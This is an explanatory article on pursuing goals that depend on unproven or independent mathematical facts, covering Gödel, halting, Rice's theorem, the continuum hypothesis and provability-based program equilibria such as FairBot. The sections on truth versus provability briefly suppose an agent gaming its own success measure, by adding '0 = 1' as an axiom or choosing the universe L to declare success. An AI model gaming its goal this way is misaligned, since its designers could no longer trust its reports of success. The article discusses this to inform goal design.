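# Pursuing goals about undecidable or unproven mathematical facts under logical uncertainty

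## Background: goals, programs, proofs and degrees of belief

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Decision theorists mostly discuss goals about the physical world, such as getting home dry or earning money. Some goals also depend on mathematics. A bettor may stand to win money if a certain digit of π is 7, and an engineer may want to run a program only if it will eventually finish. Such goals are fact-dependent, meaning that the best action depends on a mathematical fact the agent cannot change.

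The agent may be unable to find out that fact. Perhaps nobody has found a proof yet, or the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, or the calculation would take longer than the universe has existed. Logicians have studied these obstacles since the 1930s. Work on how to act despite them is more recent, and much of it comes from research on artificial agents, whose designers must specify in advance what the agent does when it cannot work out the answer.

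### Utility and credence

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that knows what each action leads to can take the action whose outcome has the highest utility. Usually it does not know, so it also needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who is all but certain of being alive now, fairly confident of staying alive until the next conference talk, and less confident that the talk will go well. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities add up. Someone with credence 0.2 in rain at noon and 0.1 in snow without rain at noon has credence 0.3 in one or the other.

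Expected utility combines the two. Suppose action g leads to outcome x₁ in case E₁, to x₂ in case E₂, and so on up to xₙ in case Eₙ. Writing p for credence and u for utility, its expected utility is

EU(g) = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

and the theory recommends the action for which this sum is largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates it with a cook who has one more egg, possibly rotten. Adding the egg gives a large omelet if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is not, while leaving it out gives a small omelet either way. Say the large omelet is worth 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0. A cook with credence 0.9 that the egg is fresh should add it, since 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 6. Below a credence of 0.6 the cook should leave it out.

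The same reasoning applies when the agent is uncertain about a digit of π instead of an egg. Suppose one ticket gives a utility of 10 if some very distant digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise, while another gives a utility of 2 whatever the digit is. With ten possible digits and no reason to favor any of them, a credence of 1/10 in 7 seems sensible. The first ticket then has an expected utility of 1, so the agent should take the second.

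The standard theory does not permit this calculation, although it looks the same as the one for the egg. In that theory, an event is a set of possible states of the world. The egg is fresh in some of those states and rotten in others, but the digits of π are the same in all of them. The event "this digit is a 7" therefore contains either every possible state or none, so its probability is exactly 1 or 0. An agent that followed the theory exactly would already be certain of the digit and of every other logical truth. No real reasoner satisfies this assumption, which is called logical omniscience.

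Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the contrast with two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given input. Emmy is part of the world in which she acts and is much smaller than it, so she cannot work out everything that follows from what she already accepts. She therefore faces logical uncertainty, which Demski and Garrabrant list among the open problems for such agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks how an agent can assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Levine's answers include logical induction, which prices sentences as if they were stocks.

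### Programs that halt and programs that run forever

A program either halts after a finite number of steps or runs forever. If it halts, an observer who watches long enough will see it halt. But a program that has not halted after a billion steps may still halt on the next one, so showing that it never will requires an argument about the program as a whole. This argument is trivial for a program that only repeats the instruction "go back to the start", but for some other programs nobody has found one.

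Many mathematical questions can be rewritten as questions about whether a program halts. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try every pair of smaller primes, and halt at the first number that no pair adds up to. It halts if and only if the conjecture is false. The same method works for any claim that all whole numbers have some property, if a computer can check the property for any single number in finite time.

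Logicians usually state such results for Turing machines, which are idealized computers with a finite table of rules and an endless tape to write on. Each line of the table is a "state", and the number of states is a rough measure of the program's size. Given enough time, a Turing machine can do any calculation an ordinary computer can.

### Proofs and axioms

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that an algorithm must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, so a program can check any formal proof. Proof checkers such as Coq and Lean have become important for arguments too long for a human referee. The main proof by Blanchard and colleagues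 covers 181,385,789 Turing machines, and Coq confirmed that it left none out.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A program can generate every proof from a set of axioms, shortest first, and compare the last line of each with the sentence to be proved. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it and halt. Otherwise, it will run forever.

Two axiom systems recur throughout the subject. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard one for the whole numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is about sets and is far stronger. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from it.

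A set of axioms is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because inconsistent axioms prove every sentence. A set of axioms is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Neither PA nor ZFC can be both consistent and complete. Kurt Gödel first proved incompleteness in 1931, for a different system and under an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. Logicians later extended the proof to other systems, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough.

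### Unproven, independent and undecidable

People use these three words almost interchangeably for mathematical questions without an answer, but they describe different situations.

A sentence is unproven if nobody yet knows a proof or a refutation of it. This status depends on what people know at the time, so it can change. For example, the longest run of any five-state Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape is 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had earlier settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this. A Coq proof appeared in 2024.

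A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if those axioms neither prove nor refute it. Independence depends on the choice of axioms and does not change over time. The consistency of PA, for instance, is independent of PA but provable in ZFC. Adding an independent sentence as an axiom makes it provable, but gives no reason to think it true.

A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the family of questions of the form "does program p halt on input x?", which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, notes that mathematicians have also called single sentences "undecidable" when they are independent of some axioms, but that modern authors mostly keep the word for families. The older usage causes confusion because a single question can never be undecidable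 in the sense that applies to families.

Suppose one program prints "true" and stops, and another prints "false" and stops. One of them correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the question is decidable, even if nobody knows which program is right. An appendix to the physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) explains how this argument extends to any finite list of questions. A list of ν yes-or-no questions has 2^ν possible answer sheets, and a program that stores the correct sheet gets every answer right. The argument fails for infinitely many questions, because a program can't store an infinite answer sheet and would have to compute the answers instead.

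For an agent with a single question, the right program exists and is one line long. The difficulty is that the agent has no reason to trust that program over its rival. The argument assumes that the question has a right answer, which is less obvious for some questions in set theory than for questions about programs.

Undecidable families and independent sentences are still connected. Suppose a program can list the axioms, and each question in an undecidable family translates into a sentence whose proof would show that the answer is yes and whose refutation would show that it is no. Poonen explains why at least one of these sentences must be independent of the axioms. If every one had a proof or a refutation, a program could answer any question in the family by listing theorems until it reached the sentence or its negation, so the family would be decidable. Infinitely many of the sentences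 must be independent, since a program could store the answers for a finite number of exceptions.

### Four test cases

Four questions, each out of reach for a different reason, serve as test cases.

Known methods would compute the 10^100th digit of π if run for long enough, and PA proves the correct answer because it can reproduce any finished calculation step by step. But every known method needs at least about 10^100 steps. At 10^18 steps per second, that would take 10^82 seconds, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

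Antihydra is a six-state Turing machine that in effect starts from 8, repeatedly increases the number by half, rounding down, and halts once it has met more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a probabilistic argument that the machine almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which includes a count of undecided machines from 30 October 2026, still lists whether Antihydra halts as an open question.

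ZFC is about infinite sets, but any contradiction in it would have a finite proof. A program that searches all ZFC proofs for a contradiction therefore halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the search runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The **continuum hypothesis** is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that it is independent of ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems, there is no indication whether the hypothesis is true, false or without a truth value.

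The digit, Antihydra and the consistency of ZFC are each questions about what some program does, but the continuum hypothesis is not. Cohen's method can make it true or false by changing which sets exist, without changing the whole numbers and so without changing what any program does. This matters for goals because no result of running a program would amount to the hypothesis being true.

If an agent's goal depends on one of these four questions, the goal might be empty, in the sense that it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent cannot change the fact, and it may never learn whether it succeeded. But the bettor with the two tickets could choose between them without changing the digit of π or learning it. A credence of 1/10 was enough, if a reasoner who is not logically omniscient is entitled to have one. For a ticket that pays out if the continuum hypothesis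 is true, it is unclear whether there is any fact for the credence to be about.

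## Statements the axioms do not settle, 1931 onwards

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that covers a modest amount of arithmetic, leaves some sentence about the whole numbers independent. An agent therefore cannot avoid goals about independent sentences of arithmetic by starting with better axioms. The meaning of such a goal depends on whether the sentence is true or false even though the axioms do not settle it.

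### How Gödel's theorems work

Let F be a set of axioms of this kind, for example PA. Gödel first gave every sentence and every proof a code number. "Number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is a claim about two numbers. A program can check this claim, and F proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Claiming that a sentence is provable in F means claiming that some number codes a proof of it.

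The next step is a lemma about self-reference. For any property of code numbers that the language of F can express, there is a sentence D that F proves equivalent to "the code of D has this property". With the property of being unprovable in F, the lemma yields a sentence G for which F proves:

G if and only if no number codes a proof of G.

Popular accounts paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this, because the lemma guarantees only that G has the same truth value as the statement that G is not provable, and the two may differ in meaning.

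If F proves G, then some number codes that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation. By the equivalence, F also proves that G is false, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which means that no number codes a proof of G, so G is true. F cannot refute G either, as long as it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is none. Rosser's version of the sentence removes this last condition.

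The second theorem comes from carrying out part of this argument inside F. F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

Adding G as an axiom produces a stronger system with a new independent sentence. Not all independent sentences are artificial. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach 0, using methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, cannot settle whether certain small Turing machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the smallest such machine at between 6 and 215 states.

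### Independent sentences of arithmetic

Suppose a bettor holds a ticket that pays out if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and someone proves that PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. The bettor has won, because if the conjecture were false, a counterexample would give a refutation in PA. Podnieks (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, notes that Paul Lévy argued this way about Fermat's last theorem in 1926. Lévy thought that the theorem might be unprovable, but that nobody would ever prove it unprovable.

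The argument does not work for every sentence of arithmetic. For example, no finite calculation could confirm or refute the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, so the bettor could learn that it was independent of PA and still not know whether it was true.

Most philosophers would say that it is still true or false, because facts about the whole numbers don't depend on what anyone can prove. The ticket then has a definite value that the bettor may never learn. The philosophers Warren and Waxman agree that there seems to be a fact of the matter even about arithmetical claims that humans will never prove or refute, but they find it unclear how this could be so.

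### Three views of the continuum hypothesis

In 1938 Gödel built a universe of sets, which he called L, in stages that each add only the sets definable from earlier ones. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does the continuum hypothesis. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot refute the hypothesis. In 1963 Cohen introduced forcing, a method of enlarging a universe of sets. He used it to add so many real numbers that some infinite sets fell between the whole numbers and the real numbers in size, while the axioms of ZFC remained true. So ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the hypothesis either.

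Forcing can also make the continuum hypothesis true. Hamkins (2011), in *The set-theoretic multiverse*, compares the hypothesis to a light switch, since every universe of sets has one enlargement in which it fails and another in which it holds. The enlargement in which it holds adds no real numbers, but it adds a one-to-one matching that makes the sets of intermediate size as large as the set of real numbers.

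A person owns a ticket that pays 10 if the continuum hypothesis is true, and can sell it for 4. Whether to sell depends partly on what the owner thinks the hypothesis is about.

Gödel held that the question has one right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes this view as holding that independence shows only how little the present axioms capture, and that the remedy is to find better ones. On this view, the owner is in much the same position as the bettor on a digit of π, and should keep the ticket if their credence in the hypothesis is above 0.4. But no calculation would reveal the answer, and any evidence would have to come from arguments for new axioms.

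The logician Solomon Feferman thought the question was not definite enough to have an answer. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) called this a "gut feeling" supported by history and philosophy. Mathematicians had repeatedly failed to settle the hypothesis, and a result by Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay appeared to block a large class of proposed solutions. The hypothesis also concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, and Feferman considered the notion of an arbitrary set too vague to fix an answer. If Feferman was right, the owner should sell the ticket. A credence of 1/2 would be inappropriate because it expresses ignorance of a fact, and on this view there is no fact. A ticket on the negation would be just as worthless, so even someone holding both tickets would not be sure of receiving 10.

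Rathjen (2016), in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*, proved a conjecture of Feferman's that makes Feferman's view more precise. It concerns a set theory that assumes "either S or not S" only for sentences about collections it treats as definite. This theory does not prove "either the continuum hypothesis or its negation". The theorem is unlikely to persuade anyone who finds the notion of an arbitrary set clear, since they have no reason to give up ordinary logic here. Feferman's case still depends on a judgment about how clear a concept has to be, and that standard is rather vague.

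Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. On this view the question is already settled, because set theorists know in great detail how to make the hypothesis hold or fail. The ticket is incomplete, like a bet on rain that does not name a city. It pays 10 if it specifies L and nothing if it specifies Cohen's enlargement of L. An agent whose only goal was "let the continuum hypothesis be true" could count itself successful by deciding to do its mathematics in L.

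### Which sentences have determinate truth values?

The philosopher Hartry Field separates truth from determinate truth. Field (1998), in *Simpson query*, gives the example of George, who is borderline bald. "George is bald or George is not bald" is true, so one of the halves is true, but it is not determinate which. Field thinks the word "set" is similarly indeterminate, because nothing in how people use it excludes all the unintended universes. On this view, the continuum hypothesis is true or false, but neither determinately true nor determinately false.

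Field is reluctant to extend this to arithmetic, although arithmetic has unintended interpretations too. The axioms of PA hold in "nonstandard" structures, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further elements that can't be reached by counting up from 0. In some of these structures Gödel's sentence G is false, because one of the extra elements counts as the code of a proof of G. Requiring every number to be finitely many steps from 0 would exclude the nonstandard structures, but then something has to fix the meaning of "finitely many".

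Field proposed that the physical world might give "finite" a determinate meaning. Suppose there are arbitrarily long finite sequences of events, each with a first and a last event and at least a second between any two, but no infinite sequences of this kind. Then a collection is finite if and only if its members can each be paired with a different event in one such sequence. If the physical terms have determinate meanings, so does "finite", and every sentence of arithmetic is determinately true or false. This argument does not extend to the typical independent sentences of set theory.

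Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, objected that the assumption about time already contains the word "finite". Anyone who doubts that the word has a determinate meaning when applied to numbers will also doubt it when applied to events. Field (1998), in the exchange to which Podnieks contributed, conceded that the proposal would not convince such a person, and said it was meant for the great majority who take "finite" to be determinate and wonder how it can be so.

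If the assumption about time is wrong, Field sees a strong case that no independent sentence of arithmetic is determinately true or false, though he finds this view unattractive. He adds that the argument about Goldbach's conjecture would then fail, because the truth of every genuine instance would not make the general claim determinately true. Hamkins also doubts that the whole numbers are unique. In 2011 he expected someone to find an equivalent of forcing for arithmetic, but this was only a prediction, while set theorists had already used forcing on the continuum hypothesis for decades. There is also a practical reason to treat arithmetic differently from the continuum hypothesis, since an agent that runs a program and waits for it to halt already relies on the idea of a finite number of steps.

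### Adopting stronger axioms

An agent that wants to know whether an independent sentence is true has to go beyond its present axioms. The safest addition is probably the statement that those axioms are consistent, since anyone who trusts PA has reason to think it consistent. Turing investigated repeating this step in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). The construction starts with PA, adds the statement that PA is consistent, then adds the statement that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many rounds, it combines all these systems into one and continues from there.

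Turing proved that after infinitely many rounds of adding consistency statements, one more round is enough to prove any true sentence of Goldbach's type, meaning one that attributes a checkable property to every whole number. Combining infinitely many systems requires a program that lists them, and many different programs will do. For a given sentence S, Turing used a program that lists the usual systems unless it finds a counterexample to S, in which case it departs from that list. The combined system, together with the statement that it is consistent, proves S. But an agent must already know that S is true to be sure that the program never departs from the list, so the theorem gives the agent no way around incompleteness. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing. Feferman later proved a much stronger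 theorem by adding principles stating that whatever a system proves is true, but his theorem gives an agent no easier way to find the right list.

A bolder way to extend ZFC is to add large cardinal axioms, which assert the existence of infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any. These axioms imply that ZFC is consistent, and they settle many questions that ZFC leaves open. For example, some of them imply that every set of real numbers with a certain fairly simple form of definition has a well-defined size, in the sense of length. Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would also settle the continuum hypothesis, but the standard ones cannot.

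Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, describe the two usual grounds for accepting a new axiom, its intuitive plausibility and its desirable consequences, and doubt that the line between them is sharp. Plausibility has not been enough to settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1986 Chris Freiling imagined assigning to each real number x a set f(x) no larger than the set of whole numbers, and then throwing two darts at the real line. The first lands at x and the second at y. Since f(x) is tiny compared with the line, y should almost surely fall outside it. The order of the throws should not matter, so x should almost surely fall outside f(y) too. Freiling proposed as an axiom that for every such assignment there are some x and y such that y is outside f(x) and x is outside f(y), and proved this equivalent to the negation of the continuum hypothesis.

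Most mathematicians did not accept the argument, because they knew of sets so irregular that such probabilities make no sense. Hamkins expects every similar attempt to fail. He argues that set theorists have worked in universes where the hypothesis holds and in others where it fails, so they will not find a principle obvious if it makes half of that experience an illusion. This is a prediction about what set theorists will accept, so someone who believes in a single right answer can reply that familiarity with other universes is no evidence about the real one.

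### Truth or provability as the goal

Two agents have different goals about the sentence "PA is consistent". The first scores 10 if the sentence is true, and the second scores 10 if PA proves it. Each can take a guaranteed 6 instead. The first agent is almost sure that PA is consistent, so it should gamble. The second should take the 6, because if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so the second agent's gamble would succeed and the first agent's would fail.

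If the second agent's goal is "provable in my axioms" and it can change those axioms, it can adopt the sentence as an axiom, which gives it a one-line proof. If it scores points for many sentences, it can adopt "0 = 1" and prove them all. The first agent gains nothing from either change, since no choice of axioms affects whether PA contains a contradiction. It has reason to adopt new axioms only if it expects them to lead it to true conclusions.

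An agent required to keep its axioms consistent can still adopt false ones. If PA is consistent, it remains so after adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because a contradiction in the new system would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. From the new axiom the agent can prove that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually halts. An engineer who trusted this proof would start the search expecting it to finish, but it would run forever. A designer could instead score the agent on what PA proves, whatever axioms the agent adopts. That removes the incentive to change axioms, but the agent then gets no credit for true sentences that PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem.

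Truth is harder to use as a goal. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences, so a designer cannot write the general goal "assert only truths" in that language. A goal about a single sentence S avoids this problem because "S is true" can be written as S. But the agent may never be able to check whether it has succeeded, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

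### Can a goal about an indeterminate sentence have content?

If the continuum hypothesis has no determinate truth value, a goal that it be true seems empty, because nothing would count as success or failure. The designer can make the goal more precise. For example, "The continuum hypothesis holds in L" is a theorem, and "ZFC proves the continuum hypothesis" is false if ZFC is consistent. The designer might also borrow Field's distinction and require the hypothesis to be determinately true, in which case a ticket on the hypothesis and a ticket on its negation would both lose. Hamkins's position also allows a more precise goal, since a set theorist can choose one universe and reason as if there were no others.

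This reply does give the goal content, but someone has to choose among versions with opposite answers. If the agent chooses, it can pick L and declare success, much as the agent that scored itself on provability could add an axiom. The designer therefore has to choose, based on what the goal was for. A designer who needs a consistent theory with certain consequences may have good reason to prefer one version, but no version provides what the designer wanted if the aim was only to know whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

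The more precise versions also depend on arithmetic. "ZFC proves S" means that some finite list of sentences is a proof of S, so it has a determinate truth value only if "finite" has a determinate meaning. Anyone who accepts that every program either halts or runs forever has already accepted that "ZFC proves S" has a determinate truth value, because a program that searches for a ZFC proof of S halts if and only if one exists.

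## Goals that depend on what another program does, 1936 onwards

Every program either halts or runs forever, but an agent whose goal depends on which happens has to find out. An engineer who wants to run only programs that halt would like a checker that gives the right answer for every program and input. Turing's 1936 result rules out such a checker, and the proof shows how to construct, for any proposed checker, a case where it fails.

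### Why no program decides halting

Suppose a program H always answers correctly whether program p halts on input x. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as an input. A programmer could then use H to write a new program D, which takes a program p as its input and works as follows:

1. D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If the answer is yes, D enters an endless loop.
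3. If the answer is no, D halts.

When D is run on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that D will halt, and it halts if H outputs that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

A more cautious checker might never return an answer about D. D would then wait forever, so the correct answer is that D does not halt. Someone who trusts the checker can therefore work out an answer that the checker never returns.

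### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost every other question about a program's behavior. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Two programs that always give the same outputs share all these properties, even if their code differs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

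No program can decide, for every program, whether it outputs 7 on at least one input. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program p halts on any input x. We would write a program R that ignores its own input, runs p on x without showing the result, and then outputs 7. R outputs 7 if and only if p halts on x, so the checker's answer about R would settle whether p halts on x, which no program can do for every p and x.

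The general proof is similar. Suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the negation instead, since deciding one decides the other.) Some program Q has the property. R runs p on x and, if that finishes, does whatever Q would do with R's input. If p halts on x, R computes the same thing as Q and has the property. If not, R never halts on any input and lacks it. Some properties, such as halting on every input, are harder to decide than halting on a given input.

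Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to AI systems and concludes that no algorithm can certify safe behavior infallibly, completely and tractably over unbounded inputs. An incomplete certifier, which may reject some safe systems, can still be right about every system it accepts. Rice's theorem also does not rule out a proof that one particular system is safe.

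### Running only programs that never output 7

An agent with the goal "run only programs that never output 7" can meet it by running nothing. The goal becomes impossible to follow if the agent must also run every program that never outputs 7, because it would then have to determine whether each possible program ever outputs 7. An agent that is allowed to reject some harmless programs has several options.

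The agent can require whoever supplies the program to also supply a formal proof that it never outputs 7, which the agent then runs through a proof checker. It rejects any program that comes without a proof, including harmless ones. Some harmless programs have no such proof, because whether a program ever outputs 7 is undecidable, and so some instances of the question are independent of the axioms.

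A proof that a program never outputs 7 can be trusted even if some of its axioms are false, as long as the axioms are consistent and include PA. If the program did output 7 on some input, PA could prove this by reproducing the calculation, so consistent axioms that include PA could not prove that it never does. An agent that adopted the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" could therefore safely use its proofs to avoid programs that output 7, but not to run only programs that halt.

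A time limit also makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program outputs 7 within a million steps on a given input, the agent can run it for a million steps. In principle, the agent can check all inputs this way, because a program can read at most a million symbols in that time, which leaves a finite but enormous number of cases.

If a programming language requires every loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts, every program halts, and the agent can learn what a program does on one input by running it. But it is still undecidable whether a program outputs 7 on at least one input. For any program p in an unrestricted language and any input x, a program in the restricted language can take a number n, simulate p on x for n steps, and output 7 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether this program ever outputs 7 would decide whether p halts on x. A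 fixed limit on memory, including the space for the input, does make the question decidable. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if it is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated one and will never halt. With 300 bits, that is already about 2 × 10^90 steps.

The agent can also run each program inside another program that blocks any 7. The combination meets the goal, though it may no longer do what the original was for. Or the agent can replace the property with one that is easier to check. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, needed to know whether a program's output depended on certain private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test, so they check whether the program reads the numbers while it runs. This wrongly flags a program that reads the numbers but ignores them, but it never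 misses one whose output depends on them.

### When the other program is a player

Predicting a program is more complicated if that program is also trying to predict the agent. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both defect.

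In another version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied this version in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs, one per player, where no player can gain by submitting a different one.

CliqueBot, for example, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to another program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players can reach, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. But the programs in the proof compare text, and adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes both copies defect.

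It would be better to cooperate with any program that cooperates in return. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every opponent whether that opponent will cooperate. A player can still require a proof, as the agent did with programs that never output 7. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

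Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is not obvious. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, which seems to lead to an endless regress and then to defection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

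### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence S, if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S.

Anyone who trusts PA would accept the sentence in quotation marks for every S, but PA can prove that sentence only when it also proves S. If S is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

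The proof uses the same lemma about self-reference as Gödel's. Assume that PA proves "if S is provable, then S".

1. By the lemma, there is a sentence T that PA proves equivalent to "if T is provable, then S".
2. Suppose T is provable. Then PA proves "if T is provable, then S". PA can also check the proof of T, so it proves "T is provable". Together these give a proof of S.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if T is provable, then S is provable".
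4. Combining this with the assumption, PA proves "if T is provable, then S".
5. That sentence is equivalent to T, so PA proves T.
6. PA can check this proof too, so it proves "T is provable". By step 4, it proves S.

### How two FairBots cooperate

Call the two copies FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument by Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, runs as follows:

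1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, so PA proves "if A is provable, then B". In the same way, PA proves "if B is provable, then A".
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately.
3. PA therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate, and each FairBot cooperates because of it. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot defects too.

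The argument works less well for mutual defection. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot in general show that no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the opponent cooperates.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program with the opposite default, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though CUPOD seems the more generous program because it cooperates by default.

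### Sensitivity to the proof system

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or different axioms. It is enough that both sets of axioms include a common core strong enough to prove that the two programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one whose axioms include "PA is consistent".

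The choice of axioms matters more for other programs. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof has to use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that PA does not prove that the program cooperates, and PA alone cannot show this. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would not even cooperate with itself.

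### Sensitivity to the search budget

FairBot as defined above is not really a program, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). Critch's version searches only proofs of at most k characters, so it always finishes.

Critch then needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let S(k) be a claim about the number k, and suppose the axioms prove, for all sufficiently large k, "if S(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then S(k)". The theorem then guarantees that S(k) has a proof of at most k characters for every k above some threshold. The regress fits within the length limit because the proof only has to mention k, and the number of digits in k grows far more slowly than k. Two FairBots with the same limit k therefore cooperate if k is large enough.

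In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, according to Levine, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean for one specific system, PA plus an axiom about the two actions. Critch had assumed that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a much looser bound for their system and showed that it is enough.

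Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. Levine's September 2026 survey lists two open questions: how much longer the proof in the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than the proof in its hypothesis, and what explicit budget guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. The Lean proof shows that a threshold exists without computing it, so a designer who set k to a billion could not yet use the theorem to show that two copies would cooperate.

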